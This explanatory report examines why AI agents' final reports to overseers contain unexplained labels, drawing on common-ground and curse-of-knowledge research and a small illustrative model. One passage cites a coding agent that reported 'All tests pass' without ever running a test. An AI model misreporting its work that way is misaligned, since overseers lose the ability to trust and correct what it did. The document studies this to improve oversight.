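# Whether AI agents' reports can be understood by overseers who have not seen the work

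## Agents' reports and what their readers have not seen

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads their output and writes files, sometimes for hours. People give agents work in software development, research and business analysis. When the agent stops, it sends a message to the person who asked for the work. Some studies call this message the reply or the final summary, but here it is called the report. The overseer is the person who has to judge the work, and is often the person who asked for it. The overseer may have seen none of the work before the report arrives. These reports often contain names and refer to findings that the overseer has not seen before.

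*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from an experiment that a later section covers. The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, and a script played the researcher who gave it the work. The researcher wanted a small language model, of about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long documents almost as well as a large one, mainly through better retrieval and arrangement of passages. The researcher first asked the agent to survey the area and propose a few feasible directions. In 41 tool calls, the agent searched a literature index five times, read ten papers and ran 22 simulated studies, among other things. In its report, it wrote of one setting, "when I passed reader_size: 70B it was silently ignored". A retrieval technique called HyDE had gained 2.1 points on science documents and lost 2.2 on legal ones,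 which the agent described as "exactly R07's stated failure mode". It wrote that another result "replicates and refines R09".

R07 and R09 have a simple explanation. They are the identifiers under which the literature index returned two papers. The agent had the papers themselves in its working text, so each identifier led straight to a source. The requester never saw the index, and no library catalogue or web search will turn up a paper under the name R07. (HyDE is a different matter, because it is a published method that a researcher in the field either knows or can look up.)

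Understanding the phrase "reader_size: 70B" takes some guesswork. It is a configuration key, a named setting with its value, and it also appears in the agent's working notes. Probably the agent tried to set the size of the model that reads the retrieved passages to 70 billion parameters, and the simulator ran without applying the setting. If so, the remark is an important warning, because the requester wanted to know how close a small model could come to a large one, and the runs that should have included the large one may not have done so. The requester cannot interpret the warning as it is written.

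Jiang and colleagues gave the report to a second language model that had access only to what the requester had seen. The second model could not determine what any of the three names referred to. A person in that position could ask the agent again or search its records, but this would take up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

### How an agent works and reports

A language model produces text using only what it learned in training and its context, which is the text it receives each time it runs. The context consists of instructions, the user's messages and the record of earlier steps. The context window is the maximum length of that text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

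In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns such a model into an agent. A program sends the model the user's request together with instructions and a list of tools. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the program executes the call, adds the output to the context and runs the model again. This can happen hundreds of times within one turn. The turn ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and the program returns control to the user.

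The report is therefore the last item in a long text, and the model writes it as a continuation of that text. A user who stays at the screen may see some of the earlier items. After a long unattended run, the final message is the user's "first look at any of it", according to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*.

Long work does not fit into the context window. He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a tutorial from Anthropic, gives an agent eight review articles on organisms that scientists use to study ageing. At about 41,000 tokens each, the articles alone come to some 329,000 tokens. Models also recall material less accurately as the context fills up, so developers have a reason to keep it small even before it reaches the limit. He compares three ways to do this:

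- Compaction replaces a long work history with a summary that the agent writes, so that it can continue within its context limit.
- Tool-result clearing deletes old tool outputs and keeps only the record that the agent made the call.
- With note-taking, or memory, the agent writes files outside the context and reads them back later, sometimes in a new session days afterwards.

According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, now saves memories automatically, whereas users had to save them in earlier versions.

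All of this probably favours short names. He describes compaction as lossy by design, and a label of a few tokens is more likely to survive a summary than the page of results it refers to. Developers also encourage agents to use short pointers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that hold "lightweight identifiers", such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and load the data only when they need it. This works well for the agent because it can fetch the content with a tool, which a person reading the same identifier in a report does not have to hand.

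Jiang and colleagues' experiment had most of these features. In the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of the context, they told the agent to keep a running notes file. Once the context passed 60,000 tokens, the agent wrote a summary, and the program replaced the history with the requester's first message and this summary. Each new session began with the agent's own documents loaded as project memory. A name that the agent made up in the first session could therefore reappear in a report two sessions later, after so long in the notes that nothing marked it as new.

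Some agents also delegate work to several subagents, each of which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent then reports to a person on work it has seen only in summary.

### What the reader has seen and what only the agent has seen

Jiang and colleagues divide the material in a session into requester context and private context. The requester context contains the requester's messages, the files they provided and the agent's earlier reports. The private context is everything else the agent produced or received during the work: tool calls and their outputs, notes and documents in its workspace, summaries from compaction, and memory loaded at the start of a session. The work record is the full log of the agent's steps, and most of it is private context.

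"Private" here means unseen, not necessarily secret. In many products the overseer can open the agent's files or scroll through its log. Jiang and colleagues partly allow for this, since they do not count a file name in a report as a problem if the requester can open the file. They do count information gaps, which are expressions, such as R07, that the reader cannot interpret from the report and the requester context. Some information gaps are coined labels, which are names, numbers or short forms that the agent made up while working. R07 came from the index, so it is not a coined label, but it has the same effect on the reader.

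Because earlier reports belong to the requester context, an agent that has explained a name once may use it afterwards without explaining it again. But if compaction has replaced the agent's earlier reports with a summary, the agent may no longer have their wording, and so may be unable to check whether it explained the name. Each context can therefore contain things the other lacks, since the requester may remember things that the agent's context no longer contains.

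### Intelligible, faithful, complete and fluent reports

A report is intelligible when a reader who has only the report and the requester context can interpret it. It is faithful when its statements agree with the work record. It is complete when it includes every result the reader needs, and fluent when its prose is smooth and grammatical. A report can have any of these properties and lack another.

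A hypothetical example helps show the differences. A shop owner asks an agent whether to offer free delivery on orders above 40 euros. The agent calls this scheme "v4b" in its notes and simulates a year of orders under it. Simulated profit rises by 3 percent in ordinary months and falls by 2 percent in December. The agent could write any of the following reports.

| Sentence in the report | Has | Lacks |
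|---|---|---|
| "v4b gains 3 percent in ordinary months and loses 2 percent in December." | faithful, complete | intelligible |
| "Free delivery above 40 euros would raise your profit in every month of the year." | intelligible, fluent | faithful |
| "In ordinary months, free delivery above 40 euros raised simulated profit by 3 percent." | intelligible, faithful | complete |
| "Simulated free delivery over 40 euros: profit ordinary months up 3 percent, December down 2." | intelligible, complete | fluent |

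The owner can act on the last sentence, though it is clumsy. The second is the most dangerous because nothing in it prompts a question, and only someone with access to the work record could find the error. Real reports contain sentences like it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' reports with their logs. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass", which any programmer would understand, but it had only searched the text of the test files and had never run a test.

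Whether a report is complete depends on what it is compared with. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare it with the log of actions. The sessions they studied had a median of 59 actions, and the reports made a median of four claims about them. They point out that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log, and few people would want that. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical agent that manages someone's social media accounts and sends dozens of updates a day, so the user overlooks the one that mattered. Jiang and colleagues therefore count a missing detail as an omission only if it is a key result that the user needed, which is a more useful standard for judging a report.

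Fluency is a poor guide to the other properties, because language models write smooth prose about almost anything, including things they have not explained. Intelligibility is not quite enough to make a report useful either, and Jiang and colleagues call a report usable when it is also in the reader's language and answers the request. If an agent lists every file it changed in plain words but never answers the owner's question about delivery, its report is intelligible but not usable.

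An agent's report is distinct from the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. Researchers study separately whether people can read that reasoning and whether it reflects how the model arrived at its output. The reasoning is not addressed to the requester, who often does not receive it in full. Codex, for example, keeps reasoning as encrypted items with a readable summary attached. A model could reason in an unreadable shorthand and then report in plain English, or reason in plain English and fill its report with labels. Any reasoning the requester has not seen is part of the private context.

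### Scalable oversight and the place of reports in it

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were using it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Both problems arise with agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. In debate, one family of oversight methods, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and the person judging the arguments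 has to understand what the systems write.

The most obvious reason an overseer may read only the report is lack of time. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too difficult for experts, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who reports barely looking at raw code any more. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at one large company, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These developers also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work, so reading a report is only one part of oversight, though someone who was away while the agent worked usually starts the review there.

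Overseers with access to the full work record can still miss errors, and many will not read all of it. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who had a detailed display of the agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a paper on a tool for browsing coding agents' steps, some users cared mainly about the final outcome. Those who did consult the record typically started from an overview of the task and opened the segment relevant to a particular question, so what they checked depended on the questions the overview had prompted.

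## Theory of shared knowledge in communication

An overseer who has not seen the work has to interpret the report using what they already know. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how speakers and writers rely on their audience's knowledge, mostly in ordinary conversation between people. Their theories explain why "R07" meant nothing to the requester in the literature survey, and give some reason to expect the same failure in many other reports.

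### Common ground

Common ground is what two parties both know and know that they share. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) shows why the second condition matters with an example in which Betty emails two men that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to each separately, both know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one message to both, her visit becomes common ground, and either man can mention it to the other without explanation.

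In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) gives a stricter definition. In the simplest case, a proposition is common ground for a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. His general version replaces belief with acceptance at the first step, so that it also covers what people assume for the sake of argument. To presuppose something is to take it for granted as common ground, so a speaker's presuppositions are beliefs about what other people believe, and they can be wrong.

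By definition, a proposition is common ground only if every participant believes that it is, so one participant's confidence is not enough. When participants presuppose different things, Stalnaker calls the context defective, and he notes that this can happen without anyone noticing. Conversation often reveals the mismatch. If Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?", Bob can correct her at once. With a written report, the mismatch appears only to the reader, after the writer has finished.

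Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), argue that the endless series of beliefs has practical consequences. In their example, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann later sees both the correction and his circle, but Bob does not know this. If she now asks him whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", Bob will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, even though they both know that *Monkey Business* is showing. Clark and Marshall add further layers of belief to the story and find that each can fail in turn. But people choose phrases like this in a few seconds, so they cannot be checking an endless series of beliefs.

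Clark and Marshall propose that people establish shared knowledge by looking for a single event at which both parties and the thing in question were openly present together. Suppose Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann needs to assume only that Bob is paying attention and reasons as she does. She can then infer that he knows the candle is there, that he knows she knows it, and so on. When the evidence is weaker, she has to assume more.

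De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested this idea with stories in which two people learn of an event such as a car crash. When the two had witnessed it together, participants were on average 87.7 percent certain that the characters knew of the event and 72.5 percent certain that they held beliefs about each other's beliefs six layers deep. Participants were far less certain about the deeper layers when one character had learned of the event privately. Even then, they judged beliefs of any depth to be justified in 23.3 percent of cases, although the correct figure was zero. So even as observers, participants sometimes treated a character's private knowledge as shared.

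### Where common ground comes from

Clark and Marshall trace common ground to shared communities, shared surroundings and shared conversation. For each source, the speaker must assume certain things about the hearer. This table adds examples from agents' reports to their scheme.

| Source | What the writer has to assume | Example in an agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared community | Both belong to the community and know that they do, and everyone in it knows the thing | "HyDE", to a researcher who works on retrieval |
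| Shared surroundings | The reader is attentive and rational, and can find or remember the thing | The name of a file that the requester supplied |
| Shared conversation | In addition, the reader understood the words that introduced the thing | A delivery scheme that an earlier report explained |

R07 has no place in the table, because none of the three sources could have given the requester the name.

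The sources also work together. Once Ann has said that she bought a candle, she can refer to "the wick", because everyone knows that candles have wicks. An agent that has mentioned a customer survey can likewise refer to "the response rate". But it cannot refer to "the March anomaly", however obvious the anomaly was in the data, because readers don't expect a survey to have one.

Clark and Marshall suggest that to keep track of all this, people need something like two books in memory: an encyclopedia arranged by what each community knows, and a diary of events that includes who was present. In their example, Ann has just told Bob her theory of why the Marx brothers succeeded in Hollywood, and she turns to her cousin Charles. Although the theory is fresh in her mind, she has to explain it again from the start because Charles was not there.

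An agent has rough equivalents of the encyclopedia and the diary. Training supplies a very large encyclopedia, but the entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025) notes that chatbots belong to no profession, town or club, so their general knowledge is not organised by community as a person's is. The agent's context serves as the diary. It normally marks which items came from the user and which came from tools, so in principle an agent can work out that the requester has not seen a search index. Compaction can remove these marks, which are the part of the diary that matters for writing an intelligible report.

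### Grounding, and what a one-way report loses

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, the process by which partners in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. On this account, every contribution needs a presentation by one person and an acceptance by the other. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. In their view, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she had understood it.

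People normally look for positive evidence of acceptance, such as an "uh-huh", a fitting reply or steady attention, and don't treat a lack of complaints as enough. They take special care with names and descriptions, and can check that the listener understands one before saying more. A speaker who is unsure of a name can say it in a questioning tone and wait for a nod before going on. Someone explaining how to assemble a pump can ask whether the listener remembers the small blue cap, and give the instruction about it only after hearing "yeah".

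According to Clark and Brennan, partners try to minimise the total work they both do, and trying an uncertain name and explaining it on request may take less work than preparing a perfect description. Some carelessness is therefore reasonable, but how much depends on the medium. Face-to-face conversation has six of the eight properties they consider relevant to grounding. For example, the partners see and hear each other, and each receives an utterance as the other produces it. Email and letters have only two, which let the reader reread the message and the writer revise it before sending. A correction from the reader takes a whole new message, so writers should put more effort into avoiding the need for one. They also have time to do so, because nobody is waiting for them to finish the sentence.

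Like someone writing an email, an agent can revise its report but cannot see whether a label such as "v4b" confuses the reader. The requester may be able to send a question, but the answer arrives in another turn, perhaps after the agent has compacted its context. The overseer's reply can also mislead the agent. In conversation, a fitting reply is good evidence of understanding, but an overseer in a hurry may answer "fine, go ahead" to a report they have half understood. An agent that takes this as acceptance would then treat every name in the report as common ground.

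Readers who join late are at a particular disadvantage. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark in which people who discussed a set of picture cards matched them almost perfectly, while people who listened to recordings from the third round on got only 68 to 73 percent right. An overseer who receives a report after hours of work also arrives after the names for things have been settled, but without having heard any of the discussion.

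### Audience design and definite expressions

Writers who cannot confirm that readers have understood them have to anticipate what those readers know. Journalists and broadcasters routinely do this for a whole group of people. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, use the term "audience design" for fitting what one says to what the particular hearer or reader knows. They argue that hearers depend on it as much as speakers do. A hearer chooses between possible meanings by assuming that the speaker had good reason to expect this hearer to find the intended one from their common ground.

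One experiment they report illustrates the assumption. A researcher showed students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman, whom few people would recognise. Asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students named Reagan and did not consider Stockman. When the question was "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 took it to be about Reagan. Both questions used the phrase "this man", and the students decided which man it meant by working out what the researcher expected them to know.

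The same habit can mislead a reader when the writer has misjudged what the reader knows. A definite expression such as "the second run" presupposes that the reader can identify one particular run. Suppose an agent writes that the second run is unreliable, meaning the second of its own simulations. If the requester ran the program twice before delegating the work, they may well conclude that the agent means their second attempt. They have interpreted the phrase as a cooperative reader should, and neither side has reason to suspect a mistake.

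Readers can sometimes fill in missing background themselves. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that she had a sister, but he accepts it without objection. Philosophers call this accommodation. Stalnaker explains that it works here because Bob can assume Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he believes she has one when she takes it for granted. It also helps that Bob does not need to know anything else about the sister. An overseer who reads "the second run failed" can likewise accept that there was a second run, but cannot fill in its settings, which may be the point of the remark. Accommodation can therefore leave readers thinking they have understood a sentence when they do not know what it was meant to tell them.

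Coined labels depend on common ground even more than definite expressions do. Clark and Murphy argue that an established word has a few known senses, while a new coinage could mean indefinitely many things, which only common ground can narrow down. When they asked people to interpret a photographer's request to "do a Napoleon for the camera", most understood that the man should tuck a hand inside his coat. Nobody could interpret doing "a Nancy King to the salad" without first hearing a story about Nancy King, whom the experimenters had invented. Likewise, a requester can't interpret the label "v4b" without first being told what it refers to. A little preparation can help a lot. People read the novel verb in "herbing omelettes" faster after a sentence that mentioned seasoning, which helped less with the familiar verb "spicing".

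Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Too much detail can mislead as well as bore. As Clark and Murphy note, "sit in the desk chair" is odd in a room with one chair, because it suggests that there are other chairs to avoid. Similarly, an agent that lists every setting of a simulation may suggest that each one mattered.

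However, what the purpose requires depends on what the reader already knows, which the maxim does not specify. A writer who overestimates the reader's knowledge can follow the maxim conscientiously and still use a label, such as "v4b", that the reader does not understand.

### An illustrative model of the choice between a label and a description

In rational speech act models, a speaker chooses an utterance by weighing the chance that the listener will understand it against the effort of producing it. A small model of this kind can show how overestimating what the reader knows combines with pressure to be brief. Its numbers are invented, so it only illustrates the effect.

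Take the agent that simulated a delivery scheme for a shop owner. It can refer to the scheme with one word, "v4b", or with twelve: "the scheme that offers free delivery on every order above 40 euros". If the owner understands, that is worth 1. Each word costs an amount c. The owner understands the description with probability 0.95 and the label with probability p = 0.1, since the surrounding sentences might allow a lucky guess. The writer does not know p and estimates it as

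p' = w + (1 − w)p

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the writer's own knowledge. A writer with w = 0 judges the reader correctly. A writer with w = 1 assumes that the reader knows whatever the writer knows. To the writer, the label is worth p' − c and the description 0.95 − 12c, so the writer picks the label when

p' > 0.95 − 11c

If the penalty per word is 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.73. Since p' = 0.1 + 0.9w, the writer picks the label when w exceeds 0.7. If the penalty is 0.06, the right-hand side falls to 0.29, and the writer picks the label when w exceeds about 0.21.

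| Weight w | Cost per word | Label's value to the writer | Description's value to the writer | Choice | Reader's chance of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 | description | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.71 | description | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.23 | description | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.23 | label | 0.10 |

Neither a moderate overestimate of the reader's knowledge nor a higher penalty per word does harm on its own, but together they lead the writer to use the label. The writer then expects the reader to understand it with probability 0.55, when the true probability is 0.10.

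Either factor alone, if large enough, leads the writer to use the label. A writer with w above 0.94 uses it even when there is no penalty for length. If the penalty exceeds about 0.077 per word, even a writer who understands the reader perfectly uses the label, because the benefit of the description no longer outweighs the penalty for its length. An unexplained label is therefore not proof that the writer misjudged the reader, since the writer may have been responding to a word limit, an impatient reader or a length penalty in training.

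The model also shows roughly how much grounding helps. Suppose that each word subtracts 0.02 from the payoff and that a puzzled reader can ask a three-word question and get the description in reply. Starting with the label then has a true expected value of about 0.67, close to the 0.71 for starting with the description. In a one-way report, starting with the label has a value of only 0.08. Conversation therefore removes most of the loss from the writer's misjudgement, provided that the reader notices the problem and asks.

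The model omits the option of defining the label once and then reusing it. For a scheme mentioned five times, this takes 17 words, whereas repeating the description takes 60. Labels that have been explained can therefore save effort for both writer and reader. The model also uses a single w for everything, although a real writer might be good at judging which technical terms the reader knows and bad at judging whether the reader knows names from the writer's own notes.

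### What the theory predicts for agents' reports

If this explanation is right, reports should contain more information gaps after longer private work. Every tool call that the requester does not see gives the agent more to refer to and adds nothing to common ground. If the report stays about the same length, the agent also has fewer words for each item. Progress reports should weaken the effect, because they put some of the material in the requester's context. If gaps were as common after five minutes of work as after five hours, this would count against the explanation.

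The theory also suggests that many of the labels will come from the agent's own notes. Reusing a label from the notes takes less effort than composing a description, a difference that Clark and Brennan would call a formulation cost. The agent wrote its notes for itself, a reader with the same diary, so they don't show which labels need explaining to someone else. Jiang and colleagues searched their agents' contexts for the first appearance of each coined label in the failed reports, and found that the agent had written down more than half of them before it began the report. This fits the prediction, but it does not show that keeping notes causes the problem, because an agent without notes might coin just as many labels while writing the report.

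Naming the audience should not help much on its own. An instruction such as "write for the shop owner" identifies a community, so it may well lead an agent to replace a technical term like HyDE, but it doesn't specify which parts of the work the owner has seen. In the model, a correction to p changes the writer's estimate, p', by only 1 − w times as much. If w is 0.8 and the instruction corrects the writer's value for p from 0.5 to 0.1, p' falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. With a penalty of 0.02 per word, the label still scores higher, 0.80 to 0.71.

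This prediction is the least secure, because it assumes that the instruction does not change w. Telling an agent about a reader might prompt it to consider each name from that reader's point of view, which would lower w. An instruction that states what the reader has and has not seen should have a larger effect, since it supplies the entries missing from the diary.

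## Experiments and field studies with people who know more than their readers

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on people. None of the studies below involved an AI agent, and a language model may misjudge its reader for different reasons than a person does. But the studies show how much people's own knowledge distorts their estimates of what others know, and some also tested remedies.

### How partners shorten descriptions, and what outsiders miss

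Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how two people arrive at a name for something that has none. They seated two Stanford students on either side of an opaque screen and gave each the same 12 cards showing tangrams, figures from a Chinese puzzle that vaguely resemble people or animals. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they needed. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

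One director introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round, the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", and from the fourth round on, "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. The pairs' error rate was 2 percent.

Descriptions also became shorter within each round, as fewer cards remained to choose from. In the first round, they shortened by 4.6 words with each position in the sequence, but in the sixth by 0.4. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used this difference to rule out the simpler explanation that directors gave just enough information to distinguish each figure from those that were left, which should have made the shortening equally steep in every round. By the sixth round, what a director called a figure depended mainly on what the pair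 had already agreed.

The matchers helped the directors make their descriptions clearer. After one director said "the rabbit", the matcher answered with a hesitant "uh", so the director added that the rabbit was asleep, with its head pointing down. Another matcher repeated "putting a shoe on?" and got more details. The share of figures that needed only a single description and an "okay" rose from 18 percent in the first round to 84 percent in the sixth.

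In an older experiment, speakers shortened their descriptions only when a listener could reply. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, recount how Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer asked people to describe abstract drawings repeatedly. Some spoke to a partner who could answer "uh-huh" or "which one?", and their descriptions shrank from an average of ten words to two. One drawing went from "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "the martini". Others spoke into a tape recorder for future partners, and their descriptions did not get shorter.

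People don't necessarily shorten a description just because they have used it many times. But a label coined by an agent, such as "v4b", is short even though no reader has ever accepted it.

The names that a pair agrees on are less useful to anyone else. In Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment, the latecomers matched far fewer cards than the partners. People who listened to the recordings from the beginning did better than the latecomers but still worse than the partners. They heard every word that the matchers heard, but they couldn't say "uh" when a description meant nothing to them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) argue that collaboration helps people coordinate their beliefs about their common ground, which would explain the partners' advantage. An overseer who reads an agent's entire log is in a similar position to the listeners who heard everything, because the log contains all the information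 but nobody has stopped to explain it.

Speakers seem to know, at least roughly, that a name is shared only with the people who agreed on it. In another experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, speakers had to pick out one of three shoes and called it "the dress shoe". Most kept the phrase with the same partner even when it was the only shoe left, but tended to drop it with a new partner. Horton and Gerrig (2005) quote a speaker who called a picture "the firecracker bird" for one listener and "the black bird with uh spots of white" for another. They attribute such adjustments to ordinary memory, in which seeing a partner reminds the speaker of what the two have discussed. If this is right, a writer who cannot see the reader gets a weaker reminder.

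Practice with newcomers also helps. In *Speakers' experiences and audience design* (2002), directors changed partners twice and adjusted their descriptions more at the second change than at the first. They had apparently learned from the first newcomer what kind of description a newcomer needs.

### Descriptions written for oneself

The closest human equivalent to an agent's working notes comes from an experiment Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss published in 1989. Students described abstract line drawings, either so that they could pick out the drawings themselves later or for another student. The descriptions for another student were longer and more literal, while those for the writer's own use relied more on what the drawing reminded the writer of.

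Fussell and Krauss then tested how well people could identify the drawings from these descriptions. People did best with descriptions they had written for themselves, worse with those someone else had written for a reader, and worst with those someone else had written for personal use.

The students therefore adjusted to their audience without any feedback, and their readers benefited. The readers still did worse than writers using their own descriptions, but that comparison is a little unfair because the writers could also remember looking at the drawings and choosing the words.

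An agent that copies names from its notes into a report gives the reader the least useful kind of description. The parallel isn't exact, because the students knew from the start whom they were writing for, whereas an agent first writes notes for itself and later writes to someone else with those notes still in its context. A closer test would ask people to turn their own old notes into a message for a stranger.

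### Overestimating what other people know

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) measured how well people can ignore what they know when they predict the judgement of people who don't know it. The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate how much others know of what you know yourself.

They first gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students later saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They had to estimate what the first group had predicted on average. The actual earnings were of no use for this, since the first group had not seen them. Camerer and colleagues calculated the bias as

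bias = (estimate − first group's prediction) / (actual earnings − first group's prediction)

A bias of 0 means the informed student ignored the actual earnings, and a bias of 1 means they assumed everyone could have foreseen them. The bias is the weight w from the model of the shop owner's delivery scheme. As an invented example, suppose the first group predicted $3 and the company earned $4. An informed student who guesses that the first group said $3.40 has a bias of 0.4.

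Camerer and colleagues suspected that money or experience might remove the bias, so they tested both. Thirty-two of the informed students worked alone and earned a dollar for every estimate within 10 percent of the right answer. Thirteen of them also learned the right answer after each estimate. Two groups of nine students also traded assets that paid out the uninformed students' average prediction, so traders who let the actual earnings influence them would misprice the assets.

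The students who worked alone were biased despite the payment, and those who received feedback did no better than the rest. Only 13 people received feedback, however, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from it. Trading cut the bias by about half, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The evidence that knowledge caused the bias is stronger. When 31 other students made the same estimates without knowing the actual earnings, their guesses scattered evenly around the right answer.

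One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, illustrates how the bias might arise. It earned $3.37 per share in 1979. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced that figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. The company then earned $3.66. Someone who knows this result notices the remark about the acquisition and can easily suppose that every reader would have drawn the right conclusion from it. Readers who didn't know the result had no particular reason to notice the remark. Similarly, a writer who knows how an investigation ended may think that a hint is enough for readers who don't.

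People also don't seem to see their extra knowledge as a disadvantage. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants valued information when predicting how uninformed people would perform, even when having it reduced their earnings.

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation. She asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120, or 2.5 percent. Tappers hear the melody in their heads and find it hard to imagine the taps without it. Few messages leave out as much as a series of taps does, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary writing.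 But a bare label such as "v4b" may leave out nearly as much, because it doesn't describe the delivery scheme it refers to.

In 2005, Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues found a smaller gap with e-mail. In one of their experiments, students sent a partner a series of statements, some sarcastic and some serious, either by e-mail or by voice. Senders in both groups expected their partner to recognise the intended tone about 78 percent of the time. Partners recognised it 73 percent of the time by voice and 56 percent by e-mail, when guessing would have given 50 percent. The e-mail senders had made almost no allowance for the missing tone of voice. This experiment was about tone, so it is only indirect evidence of how well readers would understand names and references.

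Newton and Kruger measured what people expected of their audience, while a 1996 study by William Horton and Boaz Keysar examined what speakers actually said. Speakers described a target shape on a screen to a partner. A second shape, which differed in size, for example, appeared next to the target. Sometimes both people could see it, and sometimes only the speaker could. Calling the target "small" makes sense only if the partner can also see the larger shape. When speakers had time, they used such words more often if the partner could see both shapes. This difference disappeared when they had to hurry.

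Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan what to say from their own point of view and then correct it for the listener if they have time. If writers do the same, fitting a report to its reader is a separate step. An agent has time for that step but may skip it and send its first draft.

### The dispute over the size of the bias

A well-known 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom appeared to show that adults make a similar mistake even in a very simple story. In the story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

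People who knew only that the violin had been moved put the chance that Vicki would look first in the red container at 23 percent. People who knew that it was now in the red container put the chance at 34 percent, although Vicki could not have known it was there. The effect seemed to depend on whether the violin's new location was a plausible place for her to look, because people who knew that it was in a purple container elsewhere gave the red one only 19 percent.

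Birch and Bloom's study had only about 50 people in each group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment seven times, with 3,074 participants in total, in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* They measured the effect in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Birch and Bloom's result was a d of 0.469, while the seven new experiments together gave 0.20. A study would need 394 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

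Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also question whether the task measures what it is supposed to. In one experiment, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red one a higher rating than people who did not know where it was. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container should not make anyone rate the red one higher, so something else must have affected the answers. They concluded that the effect of people's own knowledge may be too small to matter much in everyday life.

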